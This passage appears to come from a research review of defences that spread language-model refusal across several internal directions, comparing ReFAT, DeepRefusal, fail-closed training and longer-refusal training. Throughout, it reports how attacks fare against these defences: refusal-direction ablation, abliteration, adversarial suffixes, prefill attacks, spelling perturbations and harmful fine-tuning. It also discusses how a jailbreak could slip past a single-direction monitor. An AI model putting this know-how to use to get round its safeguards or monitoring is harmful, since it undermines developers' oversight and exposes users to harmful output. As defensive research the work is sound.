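Training experiments come closer to isolating the effect of a bottleneck than comparisons of released models do. Researchers start from one model, change how concentrated its refusal is, and then measure how easily refusal fails. Most of the models they have used date from 2023 and 2024.

### Why refusal training produces a narrow direction

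Safety training may concentrate refusal in one direction because its example answers nearly all begin the same way. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) traced the refusal direction of a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model to the training signal from the first token of each refusal.

A simplified calculation shows why the first token could matter so much. Let h be the activation from which the model scores the next token, and let wᵢ be the vector that gives token i its score, h·wᵢ. Training on an answer that starts with token y pushes h in the direction

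w_y − Σ pᵢ wᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability the model currently gives to token i. If every refusal starts with the same word, w_y is always the same, and every example pushes the activations roughly the same way. Varied openings push them in different directions.

Labunets measured this spread with the stable rank,

(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²,

where the σ's are the sizes of the changes along perpendicular axes, starting with the largest. If the changes have size 10 along one axis and 1 along nine others, the stable rank is 1.09. If all ten are equal, it is 10. Varied openings could raise the stable rank and make refusal harder to ablate. A developer might therefore widen the bottleneck just by rewording the training answers, although the evidence comes from one small model.

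### Training a model to refuse without its main direction

Another approach is to train the model to refuse even when its refusal direction is disabled. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) do this with ReFAT, the method in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. Every four training steps, ReFAT computes a new difference-in-means direction from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. It then ablates this direction on some of the harmful requests while training the model to refuse them. It also trains the model to answer harmless requests helpfully, with nothing ablated.

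Yu and colleagues first tested whether jailbreaks work by lowering activity along the refusal direction. For four kinds of successful jailbreak, including adversarial suffixes and handwritten templates, they reset the projection onto that direction to its average for plain harmful requests. This stopped nearly all the jailbreaks in the three models they tested. The result is strong evidence for the second part of the hijacking claim, because the intervention changes only that one component. But the average can be higher than the value a particular request would have had without the jailbreak, so the intervention may sometimes have strengthened refusal as well as restoring it.

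*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* includes a similar test with a better control. A version of Gemma-2-9B with extra refusal training still answered 82% of harmful requests when their word order was reversed. The reversal cut activity along the model's refusal direction by 96%. Adding the refusal direction back lowered the attack success rate to zero, while adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80%.

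Yu and colleagues compared ReFAT with ordinary refusal training on the same data. The table gives attack success rates when an attacker ablates the refusal direction.

| Attack success rate (%) | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.3 | 50.8 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6 | 70.0 | 21.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 92.8 | 44.2 | 18.8 |

ReFAT also helped against attacks that use only text. Adversarial suffixes succeeded 28 to 58% of the time after ordinary refusal training and 12 to 17% after ReFAT, although ReFAT's training included no suffixes. General knowledge scores changed by less than one point. Some of the suffixes that still worked made Llama answer in Italian or in very informal English. Yu and colleagues suggest that a direction computed from ordinary English instructions misses such cases.

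*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes DeepRefusal, which instead computes one direction before training and keeps it fixed. Xie and colleagues had tried updating the direction during training, but the new estimates were too unstable. DeepRefusal ablates the direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens. It also gives the model the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer and trains it to refuse from there. Xie and colleagues report that the method cut attack success by about 95% across four model families and six attacks.

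Coalson and Hong, who developed fail-closed training, describe both methods as hardening the existing refusal mechanism instead of adding new ones. The distinction is less clear for ReFAT. If a model still refuses after an attacker ablates a freshly computed direction, it must be refusing by some other means, so the training has probably created or strengthened a second mechanism. But neither method requires the model to refuse with several directions blocked at once.

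### Adding directions one at a time

Fail-closed training adds that requirement, because each round blocks every direction found so far. Coalson and Hong first find a new direction with Wollschläger and colleagues' gradient method. They then train the model to refuse harmful requests while all the directions are ablated at every layer and token. On harmless requests, they keep its answers close to the original model's.

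Ablating the directions one after another would not be enough, because they may overlap. Suppose that r₁ = (1, 0, 0), r₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and x = (2, 3, 1). Removing r₁ leaves (0, 3, 1), and then removing r₂ leaves (−1.44, 1.08, 1), which has a component along r₁ again. Coalson and Hong therefore compute a matrix Q whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning all k directions and use

x' = x − Q Qᵀx.

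In the example this leaves (0, 0, 1). The quantity that training minimizes is

L = −log P(refusal | harmful request, directions removed) + λD,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's answers to harmless requests and the trained model's. With λ = 0, the training would produce a model that refuses too much. Coalson and Hong used λ = 1 and ran ten rounds, each with 5,000 harmful requests and 4,700 harmless ones, then kept the version that did best on a small validation set.

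The experiments tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters against six jailbreaks. Three of the attacks searched for new prompts against each defended model, which is a harder test than reusing prompts that worked on the undefended model. Average attack success fell to 1.6%, a reduction of 90.3 to 97.3% depending on the model.

The table compares fail-closed training with DeepRefusal and three other defences. Of those three, one trains on harmful openings followed by a refusal, and two use adversarial training, perturbing either the model's input vectors or its internal activations. The middle column averages over two ways of finding a single direction to ablate and covers four of the models. The last column is the share of 50 harmless questions that sound alarming that the models answered.

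| Average (%) | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Attack success with one direction ablated | Alarming but harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 28.4 | 75.4 | 92.4 |
| Harmful openings, then refusal | 11.1 | 12.1 | 58.8 |
| Perturbed inputs | 4.5 | 5.5 | 46.4 |
| Perturbed activations | 2.1 | 22.4 | 61.2 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3 | 11.8 | 59.6 |
| Fail-closed training | 1.6 | 2.5 | 79.6 |

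Fail-closed models had an average compliance rate of 88.5% on benign prompts, the highest of the five defences. That figure combines 97.5% on ordinary instructions with 79.6% on harmless questions that sound alarming. The undefended models would score 95.4% by the same measure. The fail-closed training had also included 200 alarming-sounding questions. The change in compliance on such questions varied a lot between models. Gemma-2-9B went from answering all of them to answering 76%, while Qwen2.5-14B answered slightly more than before.

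Training with perturbed activations stopped jailbreaks almost as well as fail-closed training did, and the difference of 0.44 percentage points could be due to chance. But ablating one difference-in-means direction still succeeded more than half the time in two of the models trained with perturbations. In one of them, Gemma-2-2B, the six jailbreaks succeeded only 3.3% of the time on average, compared with 40.9% before training. A model can therefore keep a fairly narrow bottleneck and still resist people who can only send prompts. Presumably the training makes the refusal signal harder for a prompt to suppress but doesn't give the model a backup for it.

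Coalson and Hong also tested Granite-4.1-8B, which IBM released in 2026. Fail-closed training lowered average attack success from 46.0% to 1.9%, and DeepRefusal lowered it to 0.7%. But the DeepRefusal version answered only 38% of the alarming questions, while the fail-closed version answered all of them. On this model, adding directions gave slightly less protection than DeepRefusal but caused far fewer false refusals.

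### How much of the protection comes from redundancy

Defences differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of any one difference. A cleaner experiment keeps the rest of fail-closed training the same but ablates only the newest direction in each round, so the model can go back to relying on earlier ones.

In Llama-3-8B, both the variant and the model given full fail-closed training contained several directions that could cause refusal. Ablating all ten of each model's directions together raised attack success from 0 to 97% in the variant, but only to 1% after full fail-closed training. This is the clearest evidence that training can make refusal survive the loss of several directions. However, the test favoured full fail-closed training, which had rewarded the model for refusing under nearly the same conditions.

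If the model refuses with all ten directions removed, it must be using something else, so the result does not mean that the ten serve as backups for one another. Directions six to ten were also barely active on any prompt, so removing them may have changed little. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds trained the model to refuse through nonlinear operations that their search cannot detect.

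An attacker would look for a new direction in the finished model. Coalson and Hong used gradient search to find one in the finished Llama-3-8B model. Removing it gave an attack success rate of 17%, compared with 93% in the original model. They did not search the finished model for combinations of several directions, as Piras and colleagues had done with ordinary models. Young recommends testing such defences against edits like ARA, which do not depend on finding a direction.

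Comparing the two versions also tests whether redundancy helps against prompts. On Gemma-2-2B, the four strongest attacks succeeded about five times as often against the variant as against the fully trained model. Since the fully trained model's rate was between 1 and 2%, the variant's was probably between 5 and 10%, compared with 54.8% before any training. Most of the drop in percentage points therefore came from features that the two versions share. The further fivefold reduction still matters because an attacker needs many more attempts.

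The directions also share weaknesses. In the trained Llama-3-8B, every jailbreak weakened all five active directions. Adversarial suffixes reduced each by 10 to 15%. Prompts from an evolutionary search and from a rewriting model reduced the first two by 53 to 58% and the other three by 25 to 45%. The calculation that treats the directions as independent would therefore overstate the protection, although no attack suppressed all five completely.

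Prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the start of the answer, exposed a worse weakness that the directions shared. These attacks succeeded against the trained Llama-3-8B 84 to 88% of the time, even though jailbreak prompts had a lower average success rate against it than against any other model tested. Extra directions evidently do not help much if they all act mainly when the model begins its answer. The weakness is not inevitable, since prefill attacks succeeded at most 5.5% of the time against the two Gemma models and Qwen2.5-14B.

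The trained models also remained partly vulnerable to an attack that randomly changes the spelling and capitalization of a request until the model answers. After 7,200 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 14% of requests in the trained Llama-2-7B and 12% in Gemma-2-2B, down from 98% and 82%. With DeepRefusal, the rates were 24% and 8%, so neither method was consistently better.

Adversarial training does not always spread refusal over more directions. Young reports that Lan and colleagues (2026) found that it moved the refusal representation of a 7-billion-parameter model to an earlier layer, where it still occupied few dimensions. An attacker who edits only the old layer might fail against this model and wrongly conclude that its refusal had spread out.

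### Longer refusals and entanglement

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, tried to spread refusal over several directions by training models to give longer refusals. They trained three models on 4,289 harmful requests, each answered with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical explanation, and on 5,711 harmless requests with ordinary answers to preserve other abilities. They then abliterated the original and retrained models, choosing for each the direction whose removal eliminated the most refusals while leaving at least 70% of answers coherent.

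| | Refusal score after abliteration (%) | Knowledge test, before → after (%) | Coherent answers after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, original | 20.7 | 47.5 → 46.8 | 100.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, longer refusals | 92.7 | 46.4 → 41.8 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, original | 15.1 | 65.6 → 64.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, longer refusals | 90.9 | 65.0 → 64.5 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, original | 13.6 | 60.9 → 59.6 | 100.0 |
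| Qwen2.5-1.5B, longer refusals | 96.7 | 59.6 → 54.4 | 96.2 |

Refusal scores fell by about 80 points in the original models and by 3 to 9 points in the retrained ones. The scores probably overstate the protection, because a language model assigned them by classifying answers as safe or unsafe. An edited model that wrote the neutral overview and then stopped would count as refusing, and so might one that wrote nonsense.

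In Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, the edit also damaged general ability more than it did in the original versions. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign of entanglement, meaning that refusal now shares directions with the model's other functions. If so, an attacker who removed refusal would also lose some of the abilities the attack depends on. But Qwen2.5-3B resisted the edit just as well and lost only half a point on the knowledge test, less than its original version did, so this kind of resistance does not require entanglement.

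A poorly chosen edit could also explain the extra damage more simply. If no candidate direction controls refusal, a search for the most effective one will tend to pick a direction that disrupts the model in general.

Abu Shairah and colleagues explain the resistance by showing that the retrained models kept more of their internal separation between harmful and harmless requests. They measured the distance between the average final activations for the two kinds of request. Abliteration reduced this distance by 26 to 38% in the original models and by 10 to 18% in the retrained ones. However, distance alone cannot explain the difference in refusals. After abliteration, the distance was 83 in the original Llama and 61 in the retrained version, yet the original refused about a fifth of harmful requests and the retrained version refused over nine tenths.

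Longer refusals may instead cause abliteration to miss the refusal signal. Abliteration usually computes its direction at the end of the prompt, where an ordinary model is about to refuse. At that point, the retrained models are about to write a neutral overview, as they might for a harmless question. The decision to refuse could come many tokens later and still depend on one direction. Computing the direction just before the refusal sentence would test this.

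Other researchers try to mislead the search for a refusal direction by adding decoys. Young cites an experiment in which decoy directions reduced the success rate of an automated edit on Llama-3-8B from 89% to 18%. Both kinds of defence could make abliteration fail even if refusal remained centralized.

Fail-closed training provides separate evidence that refusal and general ability can be entangled in a model's weights. Coalson and Hong used a method similar to Wei and colleagues' to remove weights that mattered for refusals but not for harmless answers. In three of the four original models, attack success reached at least 85% before accuracy on general tests fell by 8%. The models with fail-closed training typically lost about 19% of their accuracy before attack success passed 85%. Any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, so some of the successful answers from heavily damaged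 models may have been useless.

### Defences against fine-tuning

The most striking counter-evidence comes from Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, whose figures Young quotes. Abliteration had a success rate of 79 to 98% against the fine-tuning defences they tested, compared with 99% without a defence. None of those defences was meant to spread refusal over several directions.

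Kuo and colleagues also tried many edits for each request. They edited each of the model's 32 layers separately at three strengths, which gave 96 edited models, and counted a request as answered if any of them gave a harmful answer, so the 99% does not describe any one model. Their main experiments tested a defence called SEAM, which is meant to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. On one set of requests, a random edit succeeded 4% of the time, the edit that did best on a validation set succeeded 58%, and at least one of the 96 succeeded 73%. Someone who has the weights can easily make and test these edits, so the defence offers little security.

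The results for TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, are much less certain. The comparison behind Young's figure gives an attack success rate of 83%, but the main experiments, which used a different judge, gave 26% on requests from the same dataset. On another dataset, two tables that should agree give 33% and 77%. TAR also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 68% to 47%, so part of its apparent resistance may come from damage to the model.

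Kuo and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B against abliteration, using the single-layer edit that did the most damage at each stage. Abliteration's success rate fell from 99% to 65%, but harmful fine-tuning still succeeded 77% of the time, as often as before. Xie and colleagues excluded fine-tuning attacks from their study, and Coalson and Hong did not test them, so an attacker who has the weights of a fail-closed model may still be able to retrain it with little compute.

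### The cost to the developer

Spreading refusal over several directions should make some kinds of control harder for developers too. Coalson and Hong, Yu and colleagues, Abu Shairah and colleagues, and Kuo and colleagues all measured false refusals or general ability, but none measured how well a developer could steer, monitor or correct the model afterwards. Coalson and Hong's experiments do provide some relevant evidence.

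It still seems easy for a developer to make the model refuse more by adding one vector, as expected if several directions are each sufficient to cause refusal. In the trained Llama-3-8B, adding any one of three directions reduced compliance with harmless requests to below 10%, and adding either of two directions did the same in each Gemma model.

False refusals are probably harder to reduce after this training. The trained Gemma-2-9B refused 24% of the alarming but harmless questions, and a developer might try to correct this by ablating a refusal direction. But the training was meant to stop ablation of a single direction from changing the model's refusals of harmful requests, and it did. Ablation may also fail on false refusals, since they probably use the same mechanisms. The developer would then have to retrain the model.

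Spreading refusal over several directions could make monitoring harder or easier. In Llama-3-8B, the five active directions had average cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.08 on harmful requests and at most 0.03 on harmless ones. A jailbreak that weakens one direction by 58% brings its similarity down to about 0.03, so a monitor that reads only that direction could miss the attack. The less affected directions would stay at about 0.04 to 0.06, so a monitor that combined all five might detect jailbreaks that a single-direction monitor misses. These averages do not give a detection rate because they do not show how much individual requests vary.

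The two versions of fail-closed training would be a good test of these drawbacks, since they differ mainly in whether the model still refuses after losing several directions. Researchers could compare how much steering each version needs to stop false refusals without losing genuine ones, how reliably a probe detects jailbreaks in each, and how many new examples it takes to change what each refuses. The closest existing measurement is of Teo and colleagues' narrow layer, which made it much harder to increase refusal in Llama-2.
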